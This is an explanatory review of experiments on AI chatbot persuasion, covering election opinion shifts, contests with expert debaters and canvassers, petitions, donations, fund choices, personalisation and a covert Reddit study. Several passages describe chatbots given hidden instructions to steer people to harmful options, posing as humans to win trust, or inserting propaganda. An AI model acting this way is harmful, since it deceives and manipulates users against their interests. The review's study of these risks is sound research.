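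Changing people's minds about presidential candidates is harder, since many voters have already chosen one. For a *Nature* paper released alongside the one in *Science*, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat before the 2024 election with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that three rounds of messages moved people by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

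Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where supporters of the opposing side moved by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). The largest shifts came in Massachusetts, among about 500 people discussing a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. People who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. If people change their minds because they learn something, the effects should be largest on subjects they haven't thought about much, and psychedelics may well be one.

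The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy than when they discussed personality, and less persuasive when Lin and colleagues stopped them from using facts. Although the chatbots had instructions to be factual, those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others in all three countries. A campaign using such a chatbot could therefore spread falsehoods without meaning to.

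These shifts are larger than those researchers usually find for political advertising, but comparing experiments that used different people and questions is risky. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, made the comparison within one experiment. They measured the share of people who supported letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition. Chatbots raised this share by 20.3 percentage points relative to a control group, and a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. However, the video lasted at most a minute, while a typical conversation had seven turns, so the chatbots may have been more persuasive partly because they had longer to make their case.

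Chen and colleagues counted how many people crossed into support, so their 20.3 shouldn't be read as twice as large as the 10 or so points in the *Science* paper. Someone who went from "neither agree nor disagree" to mild agreement counted as a full convert, but might have moved only 15 points on a 100-point scale.

### Contests with people

Political surveys also can't show whether people were right to change their minds. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used a quiz in which every question had a correct answer. Each participant answered ten two-option questions and earned money for being right. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for either the correct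 answer or the wrong one.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% |
| Claude arguing for the correct answer | 82.4% |
| Person arguing for the correct answer | 78.0% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |
| Person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |

People working alone gave the wrong answer 30% of the time, compared with 45% when Claude argued for it, so Claude's deception raised the error rate by about 15 percentage points. Because participants lost money when they answered wrongly, the experiment directly measured harm to them, which few persuasion experiments do.

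Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. Most of the decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. When participants stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they later followed its advice 60.5% of the time rather than 72.6%. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than people overall, though it was better at misleading participants.

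Paying people to persuade does not make them good at it, so Claude may only have outperformed amateurs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that included more skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from the world championships, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

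The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance and spent about an hour and a half in practice conversations. They competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on information. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, without being told whether their partner was human. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic.

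The AI moved people by 13.9 points on average in the experiments with laypeople and debaters. It beat the debaters by 6.0 points and, in a separate experiment, the canvassers by 5.9. The canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations and had received the issues a week in advance, moved people by 6.9 points. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

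Hackenburg and colleagues then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. In the same experiment, the researchers slowed down some of the AI persuaders and limited their messages to about the length of a debater's.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Gap to the unrestricted AI |
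|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 pp |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 pp |
| Slowed and shortened AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 pp |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The coached debaters still lost to the unrestricted AI, but they tied with the restricted one. This suggests that the AI's advantage comes more from how much it can write in the time available than from its choice of words. It isn't clear whether length or speed mattered more, because the restricted AI had neither advantage.

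The chat software also hindered the human persuaders. They couldn't paste in prepared text, a restriction meant to stop them from using another AI, and they couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. People might be more persuasive if they could use prepared answers, already knew their audience, or could speak to them face to face.

### Whether the number of claims explains it

The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, human and AI persuaders no longer differed detectably in persuasiveness.

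Restricting the AI also lowered participants' ratings of it. Their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by 6 or 7. This is roughly the expected pattern if the restriction worked mainly by removing information.

Liu and colleagues had suggested a different explanation, that Claude succeeded in the quiz because it sounded more certain. It used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and persuaders who used these words more often were more successful. But in the contests with debaters and canvassers, the AI used fewer such words than its human opponents and still won.

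Chen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against a general rule that using facts makes models more persuasive. They gave several newer models the instruction to use information that had worked best in the *Science* paper, and found no overall benefit. With this instruction, the share of people GPT-5 won over fell from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points above the control group. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, also did worse. Claude and Grok did a little better, but their gains were small compared with the margins of error.

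The models followed the instruction and cited more sources and numbers, but conversations that relied more heavily on these were no more persuasive than others. The best predictor of persuasion was whether the chatbot suggested something to do, such as calling a state representative. GPT-5 did this unusually often when it had no special instructions. This analysis was exploratory, and chatbots may suggest action mainly to people who are already being persuaded.

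Part of the disagreement may come from how the groups measured evidence. Chen and colleagues had a model rate the prominence of evidence from 1 to 5, so a conversation with three well-sourced statistics could score higher than one with thirty unsourced claims. Neither group directly varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. A prompt that asks for facts can also change the tone and length of a chatbot's replies, and how closely they respond to the other person. The number of claims predicted persuasiveness well in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but this doesn't yet show that more claims cause more persuasion.

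### Donations

Participants give up no money when they move a slider on a questionnaire, so for their last experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They chose this charity to suit the human canvassers, who came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

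Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. More people gave something after talking to the AI, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, so its use of facts does not seem to have made it sound cold.

The sum was small, and participants had only just received the money as a bonus. The result still shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond opinions. Petitions and larger losses, such as those from fraud, need separate tests, which the next section covers.

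### What is left after some months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated the same issues again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

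About a seventh of the AI's original effect was left. This fits with the earlier follow-ups, which found that roughly a third or more remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness towards the researchers can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months, which is a good reason to think some of the change was real. The argument applies less to the 11 points that disappeared, which could reflect some politeness as well as forgetting and opposing arguments that people heard later.

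A campaign that reaches voters in the last week before an election does not need its effect to last. Slower changes in opinion depend on whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which these experiments did not test.

### Whether persuading with facts is manipulation

A chatbot that wins people over with facts seems to be using rational persuasion, since it gives them reasons they can inspect and reject. Ethan Porter, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Scientific American that the 2025 results show facts "can form the bedrock of successful persuasion", even when they conflict with what people already believe. Vargiu and Nai take some hope from the finding that polite, evidence-based arguments worked best. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew about the attempt to persuade them in advance,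 so it wasn't hidden.

Adina Roskies, a philosopher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, welcomed the same results but warned that people are "swayed by apparent facts, regardless of their accuracy". The contests with debaters and canvassers support her warning. In those conversations, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and just as strongly associated with people feeling they had learned a lot. People were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

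People can't inspect claims very much if they can't tell which ones are false. A typical 14-minute conversation contains 37 claims, or about one every 23 seconds, and participants also have to write their own replies. Someone who can't check a statistic about hospital waiting times can reject it only by distrusting the source altogether. Participants in the quiz did become more distrustful, but they sometimes already knew the right answer, so they could tell when Claude was wrong.

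Still, someone can reason well and believe a falsehood, like a traveller who misses a train because the timetable was misprinted. Whether the timetable's publisher did anything wrong depends on how the misprint got there. Most of the false claims in these experiments don't look like deception in the strict sense, because nobody had told the models to lie and the falsehoods arose when the models were asked for more facts. The models are easier to fault under Klenk's definition of manipulation. By that definition, a chatbot that drafts 12 replies and sends the one most likely to change the listener's mind could be manipulating the listener even if that reply is accurate, because it chose the reply without regard to whether it was true.

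The harm an AI persuader does also depends on what people would have read or heard instead. Some of the models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Replacing a misleading leaflet with one of the better models could leave voters better informed. In the quiz, an honest Claude raised people's scores by 12 points.

The dispute depends partly on why making many claims persuades people, which Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot determine from their data. Each claim might persuade people a little, or more claims might make it likelier that one of them matters to a particular person. In both cases, people would be responding to reasons. But they might also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without evaluating the claims themselves. That would bypass their reasoning even if every claim were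 true. An experiment could test this by adding true but irrelevant facts to a short, sound argument. If the longer version persuaded people more, they would be responding at least partly to quantity.

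## Testing whether people act, and whether laboratory effects carry over

A chatbot can change someone's opinion without changing what they do, or the reverse. Suppose two people rate their support for a petition against child poverty from 0 to 100. The first moves from 20 to 45 after talking to a chatbot, but doesn't sign because they still mildly disagree. The second starts at 90 and stays there, but had never got round to signing and does so when the chatbot asks. A questionnaire would record a 25-point shift for the first person and none for the second, although only the second signed.

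People may also act without believing in the cause, for instance to please whoever is asking. Researchers who study behaviour therefore measure it directly. They count signatures on real petitions, give participants money to keep or donate, let them choose products, or record whether they do what a chatbot asks.

### Signing petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to get them to sign a real petition without revealing that aim. The petitions covered topics including voting reform, the treatment of pigs and facial recognition. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling. To sign, participants had to open a separate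 website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted people as signing only if they completed every step.

The conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first experiment also donated 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation. The effect was weaker on a more laborious task, in which participants could raise 3 pence for the organisation with each click of a button, up to 100 clicks. The conversation added only 2.3 clicks on average, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

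The researchers also found no sign that the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Supplying information about the issue was the best strategy for changing attitudes but the worst for winning signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. The best strategy for winning signatures raised them by 23.7 points. It let the model combine all the strategies, including helping people plan when and how they would act.

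These correlations compare versions of the chatbot, so the people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. The correlations are also imprecise. With 15 combinations, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, and the range is wider with eight strategies. All eight strategies raised signing by fairly similar amounts, which left little variation in signing for attitudes to predict.

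A further analysis suggests why the effect on attitudes might not predict the effect on signing. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who did, which political scientists call mobilisation. The analysis was exploratory, but it fits the example of the two people above. If it is right, a study of attitudes alone could miss much of what a campaign's chatbot achieves, and the ranking of models and prompts in the previous section's experiments is a poor guide to which would get people to act.

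### Choices that leave people worse off

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined choices with harmful options, whereas signing a petition does the signer little harm. The 233 participants considered everyday problems, either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem came with one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker might cost more than the budget allowed or not exist, and a harmful response to the conflict might be to withdraw or to blame oneself.

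Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the assistant was meant to help. A second had a hidden instruction to promote a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instruction plus a list of manipulative strategies from psychology.

| Switched to a harmful option | Helpful assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and strategies |
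|---|---|---|---|
| Financial problems | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(The abstract gives slightly different figures for the financial problems, but the detailed results agree with these.) The list of strategies had no detectable effect on how many people switched. Someone who wants a chatbot to manipulate customers may therefore only need to give it a goal, because the model can find tactics by itself. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial problems, 13% of those who talked to the second version and 29% of those who talked to the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, so the strategies may have made the motive easier to notice.

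More than a quarter of the financial choices moved to a harmful option after people talked to the helpful assistant. The study had no group without an assistant, so it is hard to tell whether the assistant gave poor advice or people changed their minds on their own. A bigger reservation about counting these results as behaviour is that the problems were hypothetical, and nobody spent money or had to face the friend afterwards.

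Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, paid participants according to their choices. Participants set up a virtual savings plan and picked one of two funds that followed the same index but charged different fees. If a saver pays in an amount *x* each period, a fund takes a fee β from each payment and a share α of the total at the end, so the final value is

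(*x* − β) × (1 − α) × growth

Both funds grow at the same rate whether the market rises or falls, so the better one depends only on the fees. In an invented example, fund A charges $1 per payment and 5% at the end, and fund B charges $4 per payment and 1% at the end. For someone who saves $100 each time, A leaves 99 × 0.95 = $94.05 of each payment before growth and B leaves 96 × 0.99 = $95.04, so B is better. A would be better for someone who saves only $20 each time. Few people would see at a glance which fund is better for them, but choosing the wrong one is a mistake whatever their attitude to risk.

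Compared with no advice, a chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points, and the same chatbot lowered it by 29.3 points when promoting the worse fund. Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice didn't weaken its influence. Human advisers, who earned a commission for steering participants towards a fund, had smaller effects in both directions. These results are stronger evidence of outcome harm than those from the hypothetical problems, because participants who followed the bad advice earned less money than they could have.

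### Requests from someone trusted

Fraud usually requires more than one conversation. In romance-baiting scams, criminals befriend or court people online for weeks and then persuade them to put money into fake investments. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the stage in which the scammer builds trust. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with a person and a chatbot, believing both were people. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app.

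The volunteers trusted the chatbot more, and 46% did as it asked, compared with 18% who did as the human partner asked. They sent the chatbot 70% to 80% of their messages. Some had briefly suspected that it was an AI, but nearly all of them dismissed the suspicion. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it.

In a sample this small, the gap in compliance comes to about six people. The choice of apps could also explain it, because the chatbot recommended a productivity app and the human partner a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have wanted the productivity app more. The human partners had six hours of training and did the task as part of their university jobs, so they may have been less persistent than professional criminals. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending savings to someone. The experiment gives good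 reason to think that a chatbot can win trust over a week while posing as a person, but it is not a basis for predicting how much money people would lose.

### Putting the effects on one scale

Researchers report effects on behaviour in several ways, and the same result can look large or modest depending on which one they choose. For example, if 21% of the control group signed the petition, the rise of 19.7 percentage points would mean that 40.7% signed after the persuasive conversation.

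- The difference is 40.7 − 21 = 19.7 percentage points.
- The ratio is 40.7 ÷ 21 = 1.9, so people were almost twice as likely to sign.
- The odds ratio compares the odds, which are the number of people who signed for each person who didn't. The odds rise from 21 ÷ 79 = 0.27 to 40.7 ÷ 59.3 = 0.69, which is an odds ratio of 2.6.

Readers often take an odds ratio of 2.6 to mean "2.6 times as likely", but here signing was only 1.9 times as likely. Statisticians use odds ratios partly because they treat both answers alike. Counting refusals instead of signatures turns the odds ratio from 2.6 into 1 ÷ 2.6, whereas the ratio of probabilities changes from 1.9 to 0.75, which is not 1 ÷ 1.9. Common statistical methods for yes-or-no outcomes also produce odds ratios, so many papers report them.

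Readers need the control group's rate to convert one measure into another. If only 5% of the control group had signed, the same 19.7-point increase would be a ratio of 4.9 and an odds ratio of 6.2.

| Outcome | Comparison | With AI persuasion | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a petition (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 21% (assumed) | 40.7% | 19.7 pp | 1.9 | 2.6 |
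| Choosing a sponsored e-book (Salvi and colleagues) | 22.4% | 61.2% | 38.8 pp | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Switching to a harmful financial option (Sabour and colleagues) | 28.3% | 61.4% | 33.1 pp | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Switching to a harmful emotional option (Sabour and colleagues) | 12.8% | 42.3% | 29.5 pp | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Installing an app (Gressel and colleagues) | 18% | 46% | 28 pp | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The two rows from Sabour and colleagues show that the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. The manipulative assistant increased harmful choices by a larger amount in the financial problems, but by a larger factor in the emotional ones, where few people chose badly with the helpful assistant. The difference between the two assistants is the most useful figure for estimating how many people a product would harm.

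Readers can't use the table to rank the chatbots by how dangerous they were, because the studies compared them with different things. Salvi and colleagues compared their persuasive chatbot with an ordinary search page, whereas the chatbot that asked people to install an app was compared with a human persuader.

### Misuse and covert tests outside the laboratory

Criminals already use language models. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them trafficking victims whom gangs had forced to write the messages. In late 2024 the researchers began asking about AI, and all 34 people they asked said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate messages, polish them or draft replies. None described a scam that ran without people. Insiders said forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model, and that gangs left the final step of taking the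 money to their most experienced members.

These interviews show that AI has become an ordinary tool in the scam compounds, but not how much more money the gangs take because of it. A translation tool might increase losses substantially by letting the gangs target people in more countries, even if each message were no more persuasive than before.

Evidence about political influence operations is similar. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down accounts linked to five covert campaigns run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models for tasks such as writing posts and comments. It found no sign that using the models had meaningfully increased the campaigns' audiences. Models have improved greatly since then, but a campaign still has to get people to read its posts.

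Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion outside the laboratory, on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where users state an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 comments without telling anyone that an AI had written them. In a draft paper, they reported that the comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human commenters.

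The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and objected that users had never agreed to take part. Some accounts had posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some comments drew on personal details that a model had inferred from users' earlier posts. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI content. The researchers replied that a realistic test required secrecy and that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it. The university said its ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that this advice wasn't binding. The researchers decided not to publish after the protests.

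The comments hid that an AI wrote them and also used false identities, such as that of a rape survivor. Users who gave an argument more weight because of such an identity were misled. If process harm counts, the researchers wronged those users whether or not anyone changed their mind. The result is also weak evidence about the wider public, since people on this forum have asked strangers to argue with them and award deltas partly out of courtesy.

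### Whether reach is the bottleneck

In almost all of these experiments, the researchers paid people for their attention. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, doesn't dispute the results, but he argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He points out that a chatbot can't persuade someone who never talks to it, or who closes the window when it brings up politics.

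Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At those rates, a campaign with $1 million could persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. The advantage is real, but much smaller than one might expect given that a language model can write an argument for less than a cent.

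The cost per persuaded voter is roughly the cost of getting one person into a conversation divided by the share of those people who are persuaded. With invented numbers, if it costs $5 to get a voter to talk to the chatbot and one voter in ten changes their mind, each persuaded voter costs $50. Making the chatbot's writing free would barely reduce this. If only one in a hundred changed their mind, the cost would be $500, so the estimate depends heavily on whether laboratory effects carry over.

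Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) provide the best test of that so far in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features of commercial ones and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned some participants to a version with hidden instructions. For eight weeks, this version argued against the participant's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. The other participants kept the ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

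| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 pp | 21 pp |

(A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) The open conversation had about ten times the effect. Hidden persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of nearly 3, so it was barely distinguishable from zero.

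Part of the gap arose because many participants rarely or never saw the chatbot bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants with the hidden version never saw a mention. Mentions were this rare even after the researchers, disappointed by the first five weeks, added an economics news story and suggested topics to the home page. They had also chosen the subject because it comes up easily, with economic problems appearing in 1.8% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

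But reach can't explain the whole difference. The hidden instructions raised the share of participants who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their attitudes did not shift more. The sentences about basic income had a median total length of 54 words in a hidden attempt, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and a passing remark is probably a weak argument however often people see it.

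The timing also favours the open conversation. Velez and colleagues measured its effect minutes later, while participants might have seen the hidden arguments weeks before. The follow-ups in the previous section found that most of an effect fades over months. Among participants who had an opening for the argument in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect of encountering it was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. The researchers caution against reading that figure causally, but it suggests that forgetting accounts for some of the gap.

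A company could make its chatbot argue harder or more often, but users might notice. Even these restrained instructions made participants slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it, although they used it as much as before. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The claims reached people easily, but they were so conspicuous that the attempt became a news story.

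AI can also improve a campaign's writing without bringing it more readers. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) found that a drafting tool added to the petition site Change.org changed the text of petitions but not their results.

### Where reach may be less of an obstacle

The argument about reach is strongest for politics, which most people seldom discuss with a chatbot. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in a week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. In shopping, by contrast, a customer who asks a pharmacy's chatbot for a sleep aid has raised the subject and is already attentive. Investors also bring their own questions to AI. In a survey of 836 British retail investors cited by Greubel and colleagues, 54% had used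 AI to find information about investments. The results of experiments with funds and e-books may therefore carry over better than those with political opinions, though real buyers can also compare prices, read reviews and return what they bought.

A campaign also has an easier task when it wants action rather than agreement, because it can email its own supporters. In the petition experiments, supporters changed their behaviour most.

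A small effect can decide a close election if it reaches enough people. If a chatbot had ten million users who voted, a shift of 1 percentage point would be 100,000 votes. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter, but they expect smaller ones in a prominent contest, where people hold firmer views than on basic income. Their estimate for a yes-or-no choice, like a vote, is also too imprecise to show that the true shift is above zero.

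Relationships may overcome the shortage of attention, since people return to a companion without being paid. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes long-running studies in which people wanted more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. Such dependence would keep exposing them to whatever the system was promoting. The volunteers in the scam experiment wrote far more to the chatbot than to the person, although the researchers had told them to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each.

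It is less clear whether repeated contact makes persuasion more effective. In the eight-week experiment, weekly surveys found no sign that the effect was growing. But participants with the hidden version had on average only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income, and they had used the chatbot for only a month before the persuasion began. A scammer or a companion app could raise the same subject every day with someone who already saw them as a friend.

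## Isolating the effect of personalisation

A companion app that talks to someone every day also learns a great deal about them. Personalisation, or fitting a message to an individual, can mean several different things. The pharmacy's chatbot could personalise its advice about the sleep supplement in four ways:

- It could use demographic facts, for instance by telling a 55-year-old teacher that sleep gets lighter with age.
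- It could match a personality profile, describing a tidy bedtime routine to a conscientious customer and a lively morning to an outgoing one.
- It could adapt within the conversation, and stop mentioning the price once the customer shows no interest in it.
- It could find the customer's weak point, such as her mother's dementia, and press on it.

Researchers have run randomised experiments on personalisation based on demographic facts and personality profiles. Chatbots also adapt to the user in almost any conversation, which makes the effect of adaptation hard to study separately. Researchers have hardly tested what happens when a chatbot finds a user's weak point and uses it, although this form of personalisation comes closest to manipulation.

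### The comparison that isolates it

To measure the effect of personal data, an experimenter has to change only the data the model receives. Suppose a chatbot argues for a tax on sugary drinks. One group talks to the chatbot without any personal data, and a second group talks to the same chatbot after it has received each participant's age, job and politics.

If the second group changes its mind more, the data may not be the reason. A model instructed to write for a particular person may produce warmer or more specific replies, whoever reads them. A third group therefore talks to a version given someone else's data. If the third group changes its mind as much as the second, it doesn't matter whether the data are correct. If the second group changes its mind more than both of the others, the fit between message and person explains the difference.

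Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, used all three versions, but with fundraising posts instead of conversations. They sorted American participants into 24 types by age, gender, politics and religiosity. GPT-4.5 and human writers then wrote posts for each type, as well as generic posts. The mismatched posts were those written for the type most unlike the participant, so an older, religious, right-leaning man would see one meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. Each participant saw six posts for six cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus among the charities or keep it.

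In the first study, with 658 people, personalised posts raised no more than generic ones, and posts aimed at the wrong type raised less. In the second, with 642 people, personalised posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for posts aimed at the wrong type. The gain over a generic post was about a quarter of a cent.

Personalised posts did better than mismatched ones in both studies. Without generic posts for comparison, the first study would have appeared to show that personalisation works, when the difference came from mismatched posts putting people off.

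The second study is also weaker evidence about AI than it first appears, because Caffier and colleagues reused the AI posts from the first study. Only the human posts were new, this time written by ordinary people for readers like themselves. The analysis did not show whether the extra donations went mainly to human or AI posts, but participants rated the AI's personalised and generic posts as almost equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7).

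### Ads for opposite personalities

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that people tended to judge an ad more effective when it matched their personality. They asked GPT-3 for pairs of iPhone ads, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". For each pair, 120 people indicated on a sliding scale which ad was more effective, and then took a personality test.

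Extraverts tended to prefer the ad for extraverts. People high in openness or conscientiousness also tended to prefer the ads matched to those traits, but agreeable people did not. When Matz and colleagues repeated the study with 471 people, the same three traits predicted preferences, though less strongly. People one standard deviation higher in openness preferred the matching ad by an average of 0.16 standard deviations more, compared with 0.36 in the first study. Telling participants that an AI had tailored the ads to different personalities made no detectable difference. Matz and colleagues concluded from seven studies with 1,788 people, which also covered exercise and climate action, that personalised messages had more influence than non-personalised ones.

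In the iPhone studies, however, both ads in a pair were tailored to a personality, so neither was generic. An extravert who preferred the ad for extraverts may have found it no better than a generic ad but disliked the ad for introverts, as seems to have happened in the first donation study.

People can also rate an ad as effective without buying anything or changing their mind. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) has the same limitation. In its first two studies, 440 and 804 people rated real political ads from Facebook as more persuasive when the ads suited their level of openness. By contrast, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments that measured donations. Researchers varied the emotional language and apparent personality of a chatbot that asked for money. This changed participants' trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

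### Why beating a person doesn't isolate it

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans hold ten-minute debates on topics such as school uniforms, with either GPT-4 or another participant. Some of the human and AI opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The study measured changes of opinion by having participants rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

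Debating GPT-4 when it had personal facts about the participant raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%, compared with debating a human who had no such facts. The increase may have come from the personal data or from using GPT-4 instead of a human. The AI persuaders that beat championship debaters did so without personal data.

The other groups in the experiment make it possible to separate the effects of the two changes. Each row in the table is a comparison with a human opponent who had no personal facts.

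| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with personal facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal facts | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Odds ratios multiply, so the facts' contribution to GPT-4's performance is 1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.49, a 49% increase in the odds. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, but withdrew the claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). The confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the facts may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the odds. Salvi and colleagues now advise caution about attributing GPT-4's advantage to personalisation alone.

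If the facts did help, it is unclear how. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between what GPT-4 wrote with the facts and what it wrote without them. They suspect that GPT-4 made different arguments to different people, such as an economic argument to one and a moral argument to another, but they did not test this.

The 81.2% figure is easy to misread. A month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still cited it as evidence that personalisation plays a "decisive role". That study personalised the texts for every group except the control group, which read neutral texts, so its results can't isolate the effect of personalisation.

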